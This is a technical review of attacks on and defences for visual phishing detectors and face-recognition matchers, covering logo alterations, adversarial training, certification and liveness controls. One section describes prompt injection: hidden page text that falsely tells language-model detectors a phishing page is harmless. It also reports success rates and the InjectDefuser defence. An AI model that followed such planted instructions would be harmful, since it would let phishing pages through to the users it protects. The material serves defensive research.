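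Changing the font or the capitalization of a logo's text cut PhishIntention's detection rate roughly in half, as it did Phishpedia's, so PhishIntention's ability to read text does not seem to have protected it. These tests require logos that contain text, so their mix of brands may differ from that of the unaltered pages.

Ji and colleagues also report much lower rates for the same two detectors in a second set of tests, where each altered page kept the brand's real address and should have been allowed through. Phishpedia flagged 7.3 percent of these pages after the projected gradient attack and 6.4 percent without it. These are false alarms, and reading them as detection rates would make the attack look far more effective than it was. Some of them occurred because the list of domains was incomplete. For example, it included "santander" but not "santanderbank", although both belong to the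 bank Santander.

Involution shows the effect on logo comparison more clearly because it has no domain check. It recognised 80.0 percent of the unaltered logos, 71.8 percent after the gradient attack, 56.4 percent after a colour change and 2.7 percent after removal. But when Ji and colleagues flipped the logos, Involution's rate fell to 12.7 percent, while Phishpedia's fell only from 67.7 to 64.0 percent. Phishers would therefore need different changes for different detectors, perhaps because each network learned to tolerate the variations in its training data.

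### Why the computed perturbations did so little

The small effect of the gradient attack seems to conflict with the results for birds, cars and products, where barely visible perturbations reduced accuracy to below 5 percent. The difference is probably because Ji and colleagues computed the perturbed logos on one model, which they don't name, and used them against every detector. The result therefore measures transfer for any detector built on a different model. The earlier tests on face models showed that an attack that nearly always works on the surrogate can succeed less than half the time on other models.

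Ji and colleagues pasted each altered logo back into a screenshot, so the perturbation also had to work after Phishpedia found, cropped and resized the logo to compute its embedding. An attack designed without accounting for these steps would lose some of its effect.

The test was also small, with only 110 perturbed logos, although the look-alike addresses multiplied the number of combinations. A fall from 67.7 to 57.2 percent corresponds to about 12 logos.

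We therefore can't conclude that Phishpedia resists perturbations. Its code is public, so a phisher could compute an attack directly on it and test the page before publishing. The results are more informative about a phisher who has no access to a commercial detector's model and so would also have to rely on transfer. That phisher could do better by changing the logo's colour.

### Stronger attacks on logos

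Lee and colleagues trained a network to generate the perturbations. It can alter any logo in a single pass, without a separate optimisation for each one. They trained it against logo-recognition models and tested it on three kinds: two vision transformers, ViT and Swin, and a Siamese network like the one in Phishpedia. According to Ji and colleagues, the attack significantly reduced the detection rates of leading phishing detectors.

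Ji and colleagues included this attack in their own test. Phishpedia's detection rate on look-alike domains fell from 67.7 percent to 52.7 percent with the version trained against ViT, and to 62.1 percent with the Swin version. The ViT version lowered detection more than the gradient attack did, but less than changing the font. Neither version used Phishpedia's own network in training, so poor transfer may have limited this attack as well.

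In *It Doesn't Look Like Anything to Me*, Hao, Diwan and colleagues (2024) made large, visible changes to logos, since a phisher's changes don't have to be faint. They found that changing the font of a text logo could be enough to evade detection. For logos with pictures, they used a diffusion model, which generates new versions in the style of the original. The new logo keeps the features people associate with the brand, but its embedding is far from the original's. They tested the pages against complete detectors, so each logo had to get past the steps that find and crop it as well as the comparison.

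### Can people tell?

An altered logo helps the phisher only if victims still trust the page. Hao and colleagues showed their pages to 150 people, whose detection rate was 0.59, which they describe as barely better than a coin toss. The real rate could be lower, because participants in such a study know they have to judge the pages and are probably more suspicious than people browsing normally.

Lee and colleagues also tested their logos on about 250 people. Ji and colleagues cite a third study, in which Yuan, Hao and others (2024) concluded that pages with altered visual elements threaten both people and detectors.

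There is less evidence that the colour changes and missing logos that worked so well against Phishpedia also fool users. Ji and colleagues checked 500 randomly chosen images themselves but did not run a user study, and they acknowledge that users may easily recognise some of the altered logos. We therefore don't know how many victims a phishing page loses when its logo is missing. A phisher may find it more profitable to keep a convincing logo, even if detectors sometimes catch it.

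### Do phishers compute gradients?

In 2023, Apruzzese and colleagues argued the claim in their paper's title, "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to Ji and colleagues' summary of the evidence, phishers got past detectors simply by changing the style of a company's name or stretching its logo. The review of 6,000 failures found the same kinds of changes.

Attackers also have an incentive to choose simple visual changes over gradient attacks. A gradient attack requires a model and some expertise, and it may stop working when developers retrain the detector. Changing a colour takes a few seconds, and it worked better in Ji and colleagues' test.

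But people who review missed pages by eye are unlikely to notice a faint perturbation. One of the 34 types of failure covers logos that the detector missed even though they look similar to those on the reference list. A computed perturbation could explain these misses, but so could ordinary differences in size, cropping or image compression. To find the cause, a researcher would have to compare the logo's pixels with those of the original file, and then rule out compression as the source of any difference.

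The evidence therefore supports the argument well as a description of what most phishers do, but less well as a claim that none of them use gradients. Either way, a detector's developers need to deal with recoloured and missing logos before faint noise. Ji and colleagues recommend reading the text in logos, using other parts of the page as evidence, and including altered logos in the training data.

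### Language models as detectors

Large language models can identify brands that aren't on any reference list. They learned the names, appearance and web addresses of many companies during training, and newer versions can read screenshots as well as text. A detector can use the model to classify a page as phishing or legitimate from its address, HTML and screenshot. If the logo is missing, the model can still use the company's name in the text or the wording of the login form.

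Ji and Kim compared six language models with Phishpedia and PhishIntention on 19,131 phishing pages from 2024 and the 243 genuine pages mentioned earlier. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 93.9 percent of the phishing pages, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 90.5 percent. Phishpedia flagged 35.2 percent and PhishIntention 27.9 percent. The open models ranged from about 14 percent to 70.1 percent, with Llama the highest.

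Incomplete reference lists explain some of the gap. The phishing pages imitated 253 brands, but the original lists covered only 53 of them. Adding another 190 brands raised Phishpedia's detection rate only to 43.2 percent. About 89 percent of the pages had a logo, so missing logos can't account for most of the remaining failures. Many logos probably didn't match any stored version closely enough.

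Phishpedia had done much better in the earlier test, where it flagged 88.0 percent of pages that imitated listed brands. Page selection probably contributed to the difference. The earlier test used up to 1,000 pages from each group of similar designs, while Ji and Kim kept at most three, so unusual designs counted for much more in the later test.

The language models did worse on genuine pages. GPT-4.1 flagged 2.9 percent of them and gave an uncertain answer for another 22.2 percent. An operator who also blocked the uncertain pages would stop 99.1 percent of phishing pages, but also 25.1 percent of genuine ones. GPT-4.1 took about five seconds per page, compared with just over one second for Phishpedia.

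The models were best at naming the imitated brand when they used screenshots. Gemini was right 94.6 percent of the time, and Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, was right 92.0 percent of the time. More information did not always improve the results, and text from the address and the HTML sometimes misled the models. Ji and Kim recommend starting with the screenshot and using the HTML only when the screenshot isn't enough.

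### Instructions hidden in the page

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts instructions in the material the model processes, and the model follows them. A phisher can do this easily because they write the entire page that the detector examines. They can hide the instructions in an HTML comment, which browsers don't display, or in text that is almost the same colour as the background.

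Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested this systematically. They built fake login pages for ten famous brands and gave each page an address made of random letters. When the pages contained no hidden text, all four language models identified every page as phishing. The researchers then made 2,000 versions of the pages by inserting each of 25 messages in each of eight places.

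Some messages claimed the page was harmless, for example that it belonged to a university's security training. Others told the model to act as an inattentive user, answer in the wrong format, or write a huge amount of pointless text. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against a basic prompt, more detailed instructions on how to detect phishing, and InjectDefuser, a defence that Koide and colleagues developed.

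| Model | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The false claims that a page was harmless worked best, succeeding 58.3 percent of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3 percent on Grok 4 Fast with the basic prompt. A phisher doesn't need a surrogate model or any calculation, and can reuse the same sentence on every page.

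Koide and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model fails to give a valid answer that the page is phishing, including when it refuses or answers in the wrong format. A refusal or malformed answer lets the page through only if the detector allows pages that get no valid answer. If an operator held those pages for another check instead, some of these attacks would only cause a delay. False claims of legitimacy would still work, because they can make the model give a valid but wrong answer.

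The attacks also worked on real phishing pages. Koide and colleagues inserted three kinds of message in three places on 25 pages that all four models had recognised. With the basic prompt, the attacks succeeded between 52.0 and 77.8 percent of the time. InjectDefuser reduced the success rate to 8.9 percent on GPT-5 and to between 20.4 and 48.0 percent on the other models. Because the researchers inserted the messages themselves, the results show how vulnerable the detectors are but don't measure how often phishers use this method.

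Giving the model only a screenshot, much as Ji and Kim suggest for other reasons, would remove comments and other invisible code, which were among the most effective hiding places. But faint text on the page can still reach the model. In a separate test, Koide and colleagues gave models screenshots and asked whether each page required credentials, a question several published detectors rely on. Hidden text caused failures in 20.0 percent of cases on GPT-5 and 2.5 percent on Gemma, though these rates are rough because there were only 40 cases for each model. Koide and colleagues suggest that models with better vision may be more vulnerable to this attack because they can read faint text that weaker models miss.

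InjectDefuser marks everything from the page as untrusted, tells the model to ignore any instructions in it, and rejects answers that don't have the expected format. With GPT-5, it didn't flag more genuine websites. With Gemma, the false positive rate rose from 6.5 to 25.2 percent, so some of the improvement probably came from flagging all pages more readily. The defence can also look up the domains of the brand named on the page and give them to the model as evidence. This makes false claims easier to reject, but someone again has to keep a list of brands and their domains up to date.

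## Training and certifying embeddings against perturbations

Developers can try to build a network whose embeddings move less when a phisher or an impostor changes the input. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the network on the results. Kilany and Mahfouz call it the most popular defence in face verification.

For an image classifier with weights $\theta$, pictures $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, adversarial training solves

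$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta,\;x_i+\delta_i,\;y_i)$$

The inner maximum represents an attack, which changes each picture within the budget $\varepsilon$ to raise the loss as much as possible. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. In practice the developer alternates between the two, running a short attack on a batch and then adjusting the weights. Each adjustment changes the network, so the next batch needs a new attack. These repeated attacks make adversarial training much slower than ordinary training.

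### Which picture to perturb

The formula treats each picture separately, which works for a classifier because the loss on a picture depends only on that picture and its label. A contrastive or triplet loss also depends on the other pictures in the pair or triplet. The same picture may be the positive in one triplet and the negative in another, and changing it to raise the first triplet's loss may lower the second's.

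Panum and colleagues considered three ways to adapt the formula. The most literal version perturbs the whole training set at once and looks for the combination of changes with the highest total loss. This is impractical, since training works through small batches and chooses its pairs and triplets as it goes. A cheaper version attacks each pair or triplet separately and perturbs only one of its members. The remaining version leaves the metric loss as it is and adds a penalty for sensitivity:

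$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\hat\ell(\theta,x_i)+\lambda\max_{\|z-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\|f(z)-f(x_i)\|\Big]$$

Here $\hat\ell$ is the average loss of the pairs or triplets that contain $x_i$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The penalty is the greatest distance that any allowed change to the image can move its embedding.

In their experiments, Panum and colleagues perturbed the positive, which changes only its distance to the anchor. Perturbing the anchor or the negative would change the distance between those two, and training can become unstable if that distance gets too small.

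In the earlier triplet, the customer's selfie was at a squared distance of 0.2 from the reference and the stranger's was at 1.6, so the loss was zero at a margin of 0.2. If an attack moves the customer's selfie to a squared distance of 1.5, the loss becomes 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, and training pulls the attacked selfie back towards the reference.

This trains the network directly against evasion, where a picture's embedding moves away from those of the same person. It includes no examples of impersonation, where a negative's embedding moves towards the anchor's. The network may still resist impersonation better, to the extent that training has made it less sensitive to small changes in general.

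### Results on phishing screenshots

Panum and colleagues tested their method on the VisualPhishNet screenshots, with 717 images in the test set. They counted a screenshot as correct if its nearest neighbour belonged to the same brand. They used the same attack as on birds, cars and products, which took five steps and changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 overall.

| Model | Correct before attack | Correct after attack |
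|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, ordinary training | 78.2% | 35.7% |
| Triplet loss, ordinary training | 81.9% | 20.8% |
| VisualPhishNet | 64.0% | 42.8% |
| Contrastive loss, adversarial training | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Triplet loss, adversarial training | 79.1% | 54.7% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by less than three percentage points and more than doubled the triplet model's accuracy under attack. The best model still got over 40 percent of the attacked screenshots wrong.

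The comparison with VisualPhishNet is less controlled. Abdelnabi and colleagues had also tried to make that model resist perturbations, but it uses an older network and its embeddings do not have a fixed length, which may explain some of the 14-point gap under attack.

On the other collections, adversarial training with the contrastive loss raised accuracy under attack from 0.7 to 53.6 percent for products, from 1.4 to 35.7 percent for cars, and from 3.9 to 20.3 percent for birds. Panum and colleagues describe accuracy on unaltered pictures as largely unaffected, which fits the results for birds and cars but not for products, where accuracy fell from 71.8 to 66.7 percent and the model made about 18 percent more errors.

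As in the earlier tests, these figures are only upper limits on robustness. Panum and colleagues ran a second attack, Carlini-Wagner, on models trained against an $\ell_2$ budget. On birds, the contrastive model kept 40.6 percent accuracy under that attack and 26.4 percent under the usual five-step one, so testing with Carlini-Wagner alone would have made the model look much more robust than it was. The five-step attack could also be improved, because it pushes a picture away from only one neighbour, and another picture of the same brand may still be the nearest.

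### Why stronger training can collapse the embeddings

When a network is trained with a triplet loss, training it against a strong attack can make it map every picture to nearly the same point, so a stronger attack may not give more protection than a weak one.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, Zhou and Patel (2022) define the hardness of a triplet as the distance from anchor to positive minus the distance from anchor to negative:

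$$H=d(a,p)-d(a,n)$$

The triplet loss is then $\max(0, H+\gamma)$, where $H$ is the hardness and $\gamma$ is the margin. If the margin is 0.2 and an attack has raised the hardness to 0.1, the positive is further from the anchor than the negative is, and the loss is 0.3. The network could lower the loss by learning to tell the pictures apart, or by collapsing all the embeddings onto one point. Collapse makes every distance zero, so the hardness is also zero and the loss falls to 0.2. For a milder triplet, with a hardness of −0.1 and a loss of 0.1, collapse would raise the loss to 0.2.

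Perturbations don't move the embeddings of a collapsed network, because it maps every input to the same point. A small shift under attack is therefore evidence of robustness only if the embeddings of different people are still far apart.

Zhou and Patel avoid collapse by choosing how hard each attacked triplet should become. The attack minimises

$$\max(0,\;H_D-\tilde H)^2$$

where $\tilde H$ is the hardness of the attacked triplet and $H_D$ is the chosen level. It stops once the triplet is hard enough. If $H_D$ equals the triplet's original hardness, this is ordinary training. If $H_D$ is 2, the largest value possible on the sphere, it is the full maximisation in the first formula.

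They tried several levels of hardness on the bird photographs, with a budget of 8/255, about three times what Panum and colleagues allowed. Their robustness score combines several kinds of attack, and higher is better. Ordinary training on random triplets gave 53.9 percent accuracy on unaltered pictures and a robustness score of 3.8. When the attack made random triplets as hard as semi-hard ones, the score rose to 35.1 and accuracy fell to 27.0 percent. All three harder levels they tried on random triplets collapsed the network. Starting from somewhat harder triplets and aiming for the same semi-hard level gave a compromise of 38.4 percent accuracy and a robustness score of 29.6.

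Their finished method changes the level during training. It sets

$$H_D=-\gamma\,\bar\ell$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the loss from the previous step, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Early on, when the loss is high, the target is −0.2 and the attacks are mild. As the loss falls, the target approaches zero, but it never passes the point where collapse starts to pay. Zhou and Patel report that this beat earlier defences on robustness, training time and accuracy on unaltered pictures.

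Tian, Lin and colleagues (2023) argue in *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval* that such limits leave the training attack too weak. They also object to perturbing all three pictures at once, because this divides the movement between them and each embedding shifts less. Their method instead perturbs only the anchors in one batch and only the positives and negatives in the next. To prevent collapse, they compute a version of the hardness that gives most weight to the pictures closest to the anchor, and keep it at or below zero while building the attacks. They report a gain of about 4 to 5 percent over earlier defences on two measures of robustness.

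Methods in this line achieve these gains but lose about 15 to 26 percentage points of accuracy on unperturbed inputs in bird and product datasets, according to *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*. A bank or a phishing detector could hardly accept that loss, since it would affect decisions about every genuine customer or page, while the benefit would come only under attack.

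### Ensembles and larger models

Ke trains several networks together. The method splits the training data into equal parts and trains each network on all but one of them, so that the networks differ. It computes the training attacks against the whole group by adding up the networks' gradients. In use, each network predicts a label, and the method outputs the most common one.

The table shows results for one compact network design. Each figure is the share of pictures whose nearest neighbour was correct. The attack took ten steps with a budget of 8/255.

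| Collection | Training | Before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary | 53.3% | 7.2% |
| Birds | Adversarial, one network | 53.2% | 18.0% |
| Birds | Adversarial, ensemble | 52.8% | 24.0% |
| Cars | Ordinary | 51.4% | 5.5% |
| Cars | Adversarial, one network | 40.0% | 14.2% |
| Cars | Adversarial, ensemble | 54.7% | 22.8% |
| Shop clothing | Ordinary | 61.0% | 16.3% |
| Shop clothing | Adversarial, one network | 57.3% | 38.1% |
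| Shop clothing | Adversarial, ensemble | 58.7% | 43.2% |

The ensemble loses little accuracy on unattacked pictures, and on cars it gained some. It needs more computation than a single network, because every picture has to go through all the networks. Most attacked pictures still get a wrong answer.

Ke prefers a vote to averaging the embeddings because an attacker can't compute a gradient through a vote. This is little reassurance, because the attacker can ignore the vote and add up the networks' gradients, as the training procedure does.

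Larger models may lose less performance on unaltered pictures when they are trained to be robust. According to *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, the triplet defences train small networks and don't start from a strong retrieval model. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* starts from CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and their captions. When an attacker altered the query picture, the mean average precision of ordinary CLIP fell close to zero. The adversarially trained versions kept much more of their precision under attack and lost a little on unaltered pictures. The tasks differ too much to tell how far model size explains the smaller loss.

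### From nearest neighbours to thresholds

The accuracy figures above all come from nearest-neighbour tests, but face verification has to be measured at a distance threshold. If adversarial training pushes the embeddings of strangers closer together, the nearest neighbour may still be correct, but more strangers will pass the old threshold. The operator then has to tighten the threshold to keep the false match rate (FMR) at one in 10,000, which causes more genuine customers to be rejected. To judge a robust face model, a bank would need its false non-match rate (FNMR) and the success rate of impersonation attacks, both measured at the threshold that gives the required FMR.

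For re-identification, the nearest-neighbour tests are closer to actual use. In an early attempt at a defence, Bai and colleagues trained a re-identification model, attacked every picture in its training set, and trained a new model on the original and attacked pictures together. The new model closely matched the old one on an unaltered gallery and did far better on an attacked one. But they computed all the training noise in advance, against the old model. An attacker who obtained the new model could compute new noise for it, which is the reason for repeating the attack throughout training.

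Protection also tends to be specific to the changes used in training. Kilany and Mahfouz warn that adversarially trained face models remain vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Training a logo model on faint noise does not expose it to a green version of a blue logo, which was a much bigger problem for Phishpedia than faint noise in Ji and colleagues' tests. The same training loop could use recoloured and redrawn logos instead, if the developer can list the changes a phisher is likely to make.

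### A guarantee in place of a test

A failed attack doesn't rule out a better one, so researchers use certification to try to prove that no change below a certain size can alter a decision.

The proof needs a number $L$, called a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the embedding can move:

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|\le L\,\|\delta\|$$

If a perturbation $\delta$ moves the embedding by at most $L\|\delta\|$, it changes the embedding's distance from a fixed reference by at most $L\|\delta\|$ too. Let $g$ be the gap between the current distance and the threshold. Then a perturbation with norm less than $g/L$ can't flip the decision.

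In the running example, a cosine threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a distance of 1.0. The customer's selfie is 0.45 from the reference, so it is 0.55 inside the threshold. The stranger's is 1.26 away, or 0.26 outside it. If $L = 0.25$, an invented value, no change with an $\ell_2$ length below 2.2 can reverse the customer's acceptance, and none below about 1 can reverse the stranger's refusal.

A change of 0.01 to each of the 37,632 values in a face crop has a length of $0.01\sqrt{37{,}632}$, or 1.94. So the certificate rules out evasion at that budget but leaves open whether impersonation is possible.

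For a nearest-reference rule, the safe length is half as large for the same gap. Panum and colleagues prove that if the nearest reference is closer than every other by $g$, no change of length up to $g/(2L)$ can make another reference nearest. The factor of two appears because one change can move the probe away from the right reference and towards a wrong one at the same time. With the right reference at 0.45 and the nearest wrong one at 1.26, the gap is 0.81 and the guarantee covers changes of length up to about 1.6.

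$L$ is hard to find because it has to hold for every possible input, and an attack can only show that $L$ is at least some value. A developer can get a valid upper limit by multiplying the limits of the individual layers, but the product grows quickly. If each of 50 layers could stretch distances by 10 percent, the product would be about 117. The customer's guarantee would shrink from 2.2 to 0.005, which is roughly one brightness step in one colour value of one pixel. The network's true sensitivity may be far lower, but the guarantee has to be calculated from the proven limit.

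A linear metric compares inputs after a fixed linear map, without a deep network, so the boundary between two references is flat and a formula gives the exact distance to it. For example, if the references are at 0 and 10 on a line, an input at 3 has to move 2 to reach the midpoint. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) derives a lower bound on the change needed to flip a nearest-neighbour decision, and trains the metric to increase that bound. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) also certifies a learned metric, and leaves nonlinear methods to future work. *On the robustness of metric learning* (2022) derives an upper limit on the loss an attacker can cause for a pair, and adds that limit to the training objective. Face and logo matchers are deep networks, so the exact formula doesn't apply to them.

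### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a usable $L$ for any network by changing what the system computes. The system adds random noise to the input many times, computes an embedding for each noisy copy, and averages them:

$$F(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\sigma z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. If someone changes the input slightly, the new cloud of noisy copies almost coincides with the old one, so the average can't change much, however erratic the network is on single pictures. For embeddings of length one, the averaged embedding has

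$$L=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx\frac{0.8}{\sigma}$$

*RetrievalGuard* (2022) applies smoothing to nearest-neighbour image retrieval and gives each result an $\ell_2$ radius within which no perturbation can change it.

With $\sigma = 0.25$, heavy noise of about 64 brightness steps, the formula gives $L = 3.2$. If an embedding is 0.6 closer to the correct reference than to the next nearest, the guaranteed radius is 0.6 / 6.4, or about 0.09. A change of that size, spread evenly over a face crop, alters each pixel value by about an eighth of a brightness step.

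Two averaged embeddings can't be more than 2 apart, so by this argument the radius can't exceed $1.25\sigma$, or 0.31 here. The noise has a typical length of 48, so the network has to recognise a face under noise more than 150 times as long as the largest change the argument could certify. A tighter analysis can give a somewhat larger radius. More noise would also raise the limit, but it would destroy more of the detail that separates one face from another.

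Smoothing is slow as well. ArcFace takes 15 milliseconds per picture, so processing 1,000 noisy copies one at a time would take 15 seconds. A finite sample also only estimates the true average, so the system has to subtract an allowance for sampling error from the gap, and the guarantee then holds only with high probability.

### Certified radii and visible changes

Physical and visible attacks make much larger changes than these guarantees cover. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels covers about 3 percent of a face crop. Changing each colour value under the sticker by 0.5 gives a perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 17. Even the optimistic guarantee of 2.2 from the invented $L$ would cover only about six pixels changed that much. Turning 5,000 logo pixels from pure blue to pure green changes two colour values in each pixel by the full range, for a length of 100.

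No sensible system could certify a radius of 100 for all changes, because a change of that size is enough to replace one brand's logo with another's. A useful guarantee against stickers or recolouring would have to be defined for those specific changes, for example by covering any pattern inside a small square.

The guarantee applies to the crop that enters the network, but the attacker changes the original photograph. A tiny change there could make the face detector shift its box by one pixel, which changes every sharp edge in the crop. A certificate also protects the system's decision on the unaltered picture whether that decision is right or wrong. If a morph of two faces matches both people, both matches can be certified.

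### Cleaning the input

Other defences leave the network unchanged and act on the input picture. Kilany and Mahfouz divide them into three groups. The first transforms every picture to remove noise before it reaches the matcher. The second trains a separate model to detect attacked pictures. The third, purification, repairs only the pictures that look attacked, so that genuine ones stay intact and the system doesn't reject more real customers.

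Cleaning can look very effective against an attacker who doesn't expect it. In Belousov and colleagues' tests, flipping the attacked landmark pictures restored nearly all of the search accuracy, but no longer did so once the attack took flips into account.

An attacker who knows the cleaning step $c$ includes it in the objective. To impersonate someone, they maximise $s(c(x+\delta))$, the score after cleaning, instead of $s(x+\delta)$. If the cleaner is a neural network, the gradient passes through it as through any other layer. If it rounds pixel values, which has no useful gradient, the attacker can apply the rounding when computing the score and ignore it when computing the gradient. If the cleaner is random, they average the score over many runs.

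Zhou and Patel note that many defences based on preprocessing or randomisation have remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They also cite evidence that combining weak defences doesn't produce a robust one, and that defences which only hide the gradient create a false sense of security. A developer can check for hidden gradients with a few simple tests. Accuracy should fall to nearly zero when the perturbation budget is very large, and an attack that uses the model's weights should do at least as well as one transferred from a surrogate. If either test fails, the attack is probably broken and the defence may offer no protection.

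Cleaning can also lower the scores of genuine users. If a customer's score falls from 0.55 to 0.48, a system with a threshold of 0.5 will reject them. The operator can recover some of the loss by recomputing the templates from cleaned photographs, if the service kept the photographs.

### Detecting attacked pictures

A detector gives the attacker a second condition to meet, which they can add to the same objective:

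$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ s(x+\delta)-\lambda D(x+\delta)$$

$D$ is the detector's suspicion score, and $\lambda$ is the weight the attacker gives it. The attacker can raise $\lambda$ until the picture passes the detector, then check whether it still matches the victim. The detector helps if few pictures can both pass it and match the victim within the perturbation budget. Testing only on old attacks, which were computed without the $D$ term, doesn't measure this.

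Attacks are also rare compared with genuine logins, which makes false alarms a serious problem. Suppose a bank handles a million face checks a day, ten of them attacks, and its detector catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine customers. It would flag about 10,000 people to find nine attackers. Refusing them all would add a percentage point to the FNMR, and reviewing them by hand would require a large staff. Purifying the flagged pictures and matching them again is cheaper, but the tenth attack would not be purified because the detector never flagged it.

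Neither cleaning nor noise detection addresses the frauds that police have documented. The Shanghai group submitted animated photographs of the real victims, and cleaning would preserve their faces. To stop this kind of fraud, a service has to check where the picture came from, using liveness checks and controls on the camera.

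## Controls around the matcher

Controls outside the embedding network can check where a picture came from, limit what an attacker learns, and reduce what they gain from a false match. These controls don't make embeddings harder to manipulate, so they have to keep the attacker's picture from reaching the matcher or require more evidence than a match.

### Objects shown to the camera

Liveness checks, also called presentation attack detection, can be passive or active. A passive check searches the picture for the texture of paper or a screen. An active check requires the user to perform an action, such as turning their head.

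A prepared video passes an active check if it shows the requested movements. ISO's 2025 working draft of ISO/IEC 25456, a planned standard on injection attacks, gives the example of a system that asks users to turn right then left, or left then right. One video would pass half the time. The draft suggests more than a hundred possible sequences. Choosing three different movements in order from a list of six gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 sequences, so one video would have about an 8 percent chance of fitting at least one of ten random challenges. Adding sequences doesn't stop live face-swapping software, because the attacker can perform whatever the system requests.

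A live attacker wearing adversarial glasses can still pass a liveness check that looks for real skin or asks for a head turn. Yang, Wu and colleagues (*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, 2025) counter adversarial patterns with a moving camera. Their system chooses new viewpoints and combines the observations, so a pattern has to keep working from several angles. They report a 95 percent reduction in attack success across tasks that include face recognition. A bank can't move a customer's phone camera itself, so it would have to ask the customer to do so.

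### False data streams

Attackers mainly inject false data with software that poses as a camera or that intercepts a real camera's output and replaces it. An app can look for virtual cameras, emulators that imitate a phone on a computer, and phones whose built-in restrictions have been removed. Encryption and digital signatures protect the picture on its way to the server.

With device attestation, the phone sends a signed statement about its manufacturer, its security features and the state of its software. The service checks the signature before it accepts the picture. If the camera and phone are genuine, an attacker has to present a computed perturbation physically in front of the camera, which makes the perturbation less precise.

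Attestation needs a liveness check beside it, because an intact phone will still film a screen held in front of it. Liveness checks also need attestation. In their enrolment rules, Temoshok and colleagues say that liveness checks make injection harder but can't stop every case. They require services to look for signs of virtual cameras and emulators, but only recommend attestation. For logins that compare faces on a central server, they require the service to authenticate the sensor or device. They prefer comparing faces on the user's own device, because a central server exposes more people to one attack.

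### False references

Supervised enrolment stops applicants from submitting a morphed portrait if an official photographs them on the spot. Staff who enrol people in person under NIST's rules must also check the face for artificial materials.

Online, the service relies on a document that the applicant must photograph live instead of uploading a file. Temoshok and colleagues allow automated checks to accept as many as 10 percent of fraudulent documents and reject as many as 10 percent of genuine ones. Cryptographic checks on a passport's chip can confirm that nobody has altered the stored portrait, but not that it was genuine when the passport office accepted it.

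A service can also search its existing customers for a new applicant's face. This might have linked the dozens of accounts in the Amsterdam fraud, if the blended pictures still matched one another. NIST's rules allow at most one in 1,000 of these searches to return the wrong person, and they require an employee to review a match before the service refuses anyone. They also recommend recognising devices used for repeated applications, which would expose a fraudster who tries 30 names once each.

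### Scores and repeated attempts

Withholding scores removes the equations from which an attacker can solve for a template. Rounding them is weaker than it looks. Suppose a service reports cosines, and 100 exact scores give an estimate with a cosine of 0.64 to the template, the average that Kim and colleagues reached with well-chosen directions. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 adds a typical error of $0.1/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.029, to each score. Over 100 scores at right angles, the errors have a combined length of 0.29, and the cosine becomes

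$$\frac{0.64^2}{\sqrt{0.64^2+0.29^2}}\approx 0.58$$

That is still above the strictest thresholds they estimated, although the attacker loses some accuracy when turning the estimate into a picture. Rounding scores to the nearest 0.25 would reduce the cosine to about 0.34 if the template's length were spread evenly over the 100 directions, because most would round to zero.

NIST allows ten consecutive failures before a delay and 100 before a shutdown if the system has an adequate liveness check, and five and 50 if it doesn't. A successful login should clear the count, so an attacker who makes nine attempts a day against a customer who logs in daily could collect 100 answers in 12 days without reaching the first limit. A limit on total failures over a longer period would close this gap. But stricter limits make it easier for an attacker to lock the owner out on purpose. NIST requires an alternative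 to face login, which the owner could use in that case.

These limits don't affect attackers who prepare on a surrogate model, through their own account with the same face recognition supplier, or on a public copy of a phishing detector.

### Evidence from outside the picture

When someone logs in with their face, NIST also requires a device that holds a secret key, so an attacker can't log in with a false match alone.

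Logging in with a WebAuthn key also limits the damage from a phishing page that the detector misses. The user's device selects the key by the page's domain, so a fake bank page can't obtain a response that works at the real bank. A one-time code typed by hand doesn't give this protection, because the fake page can immediately pass it on to the real bank. Checks of the page's text and address give the detector evidence that doesn't depend on the logo.

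The equivalent control in a search of camera footage is to check a match against other evidence. If two crops were taken four minutes apart by cameras two kilometres apart, they can't show the same person travelling on foot. Investigators can also check a match against payment records or a witness's account.

### What the standards test

ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) as the share of impersonation attempts with one type of fake that pass both the liveness check and the matcher. NIST requires a rate below 7 percent for remote enrolment and recommends it for logins. At 7 percent, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about half the time, so the limit is adequate only if something else also protects the account.

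The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies login technology, uses the same measure. Its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) covers matching and presentation attacks. The revision history records two IAPAR levels, 15 and 7 percent, and the addition of deepfake videos to the tests in 2023. The 2024 version added a programme for comparing selfies with identity documents.

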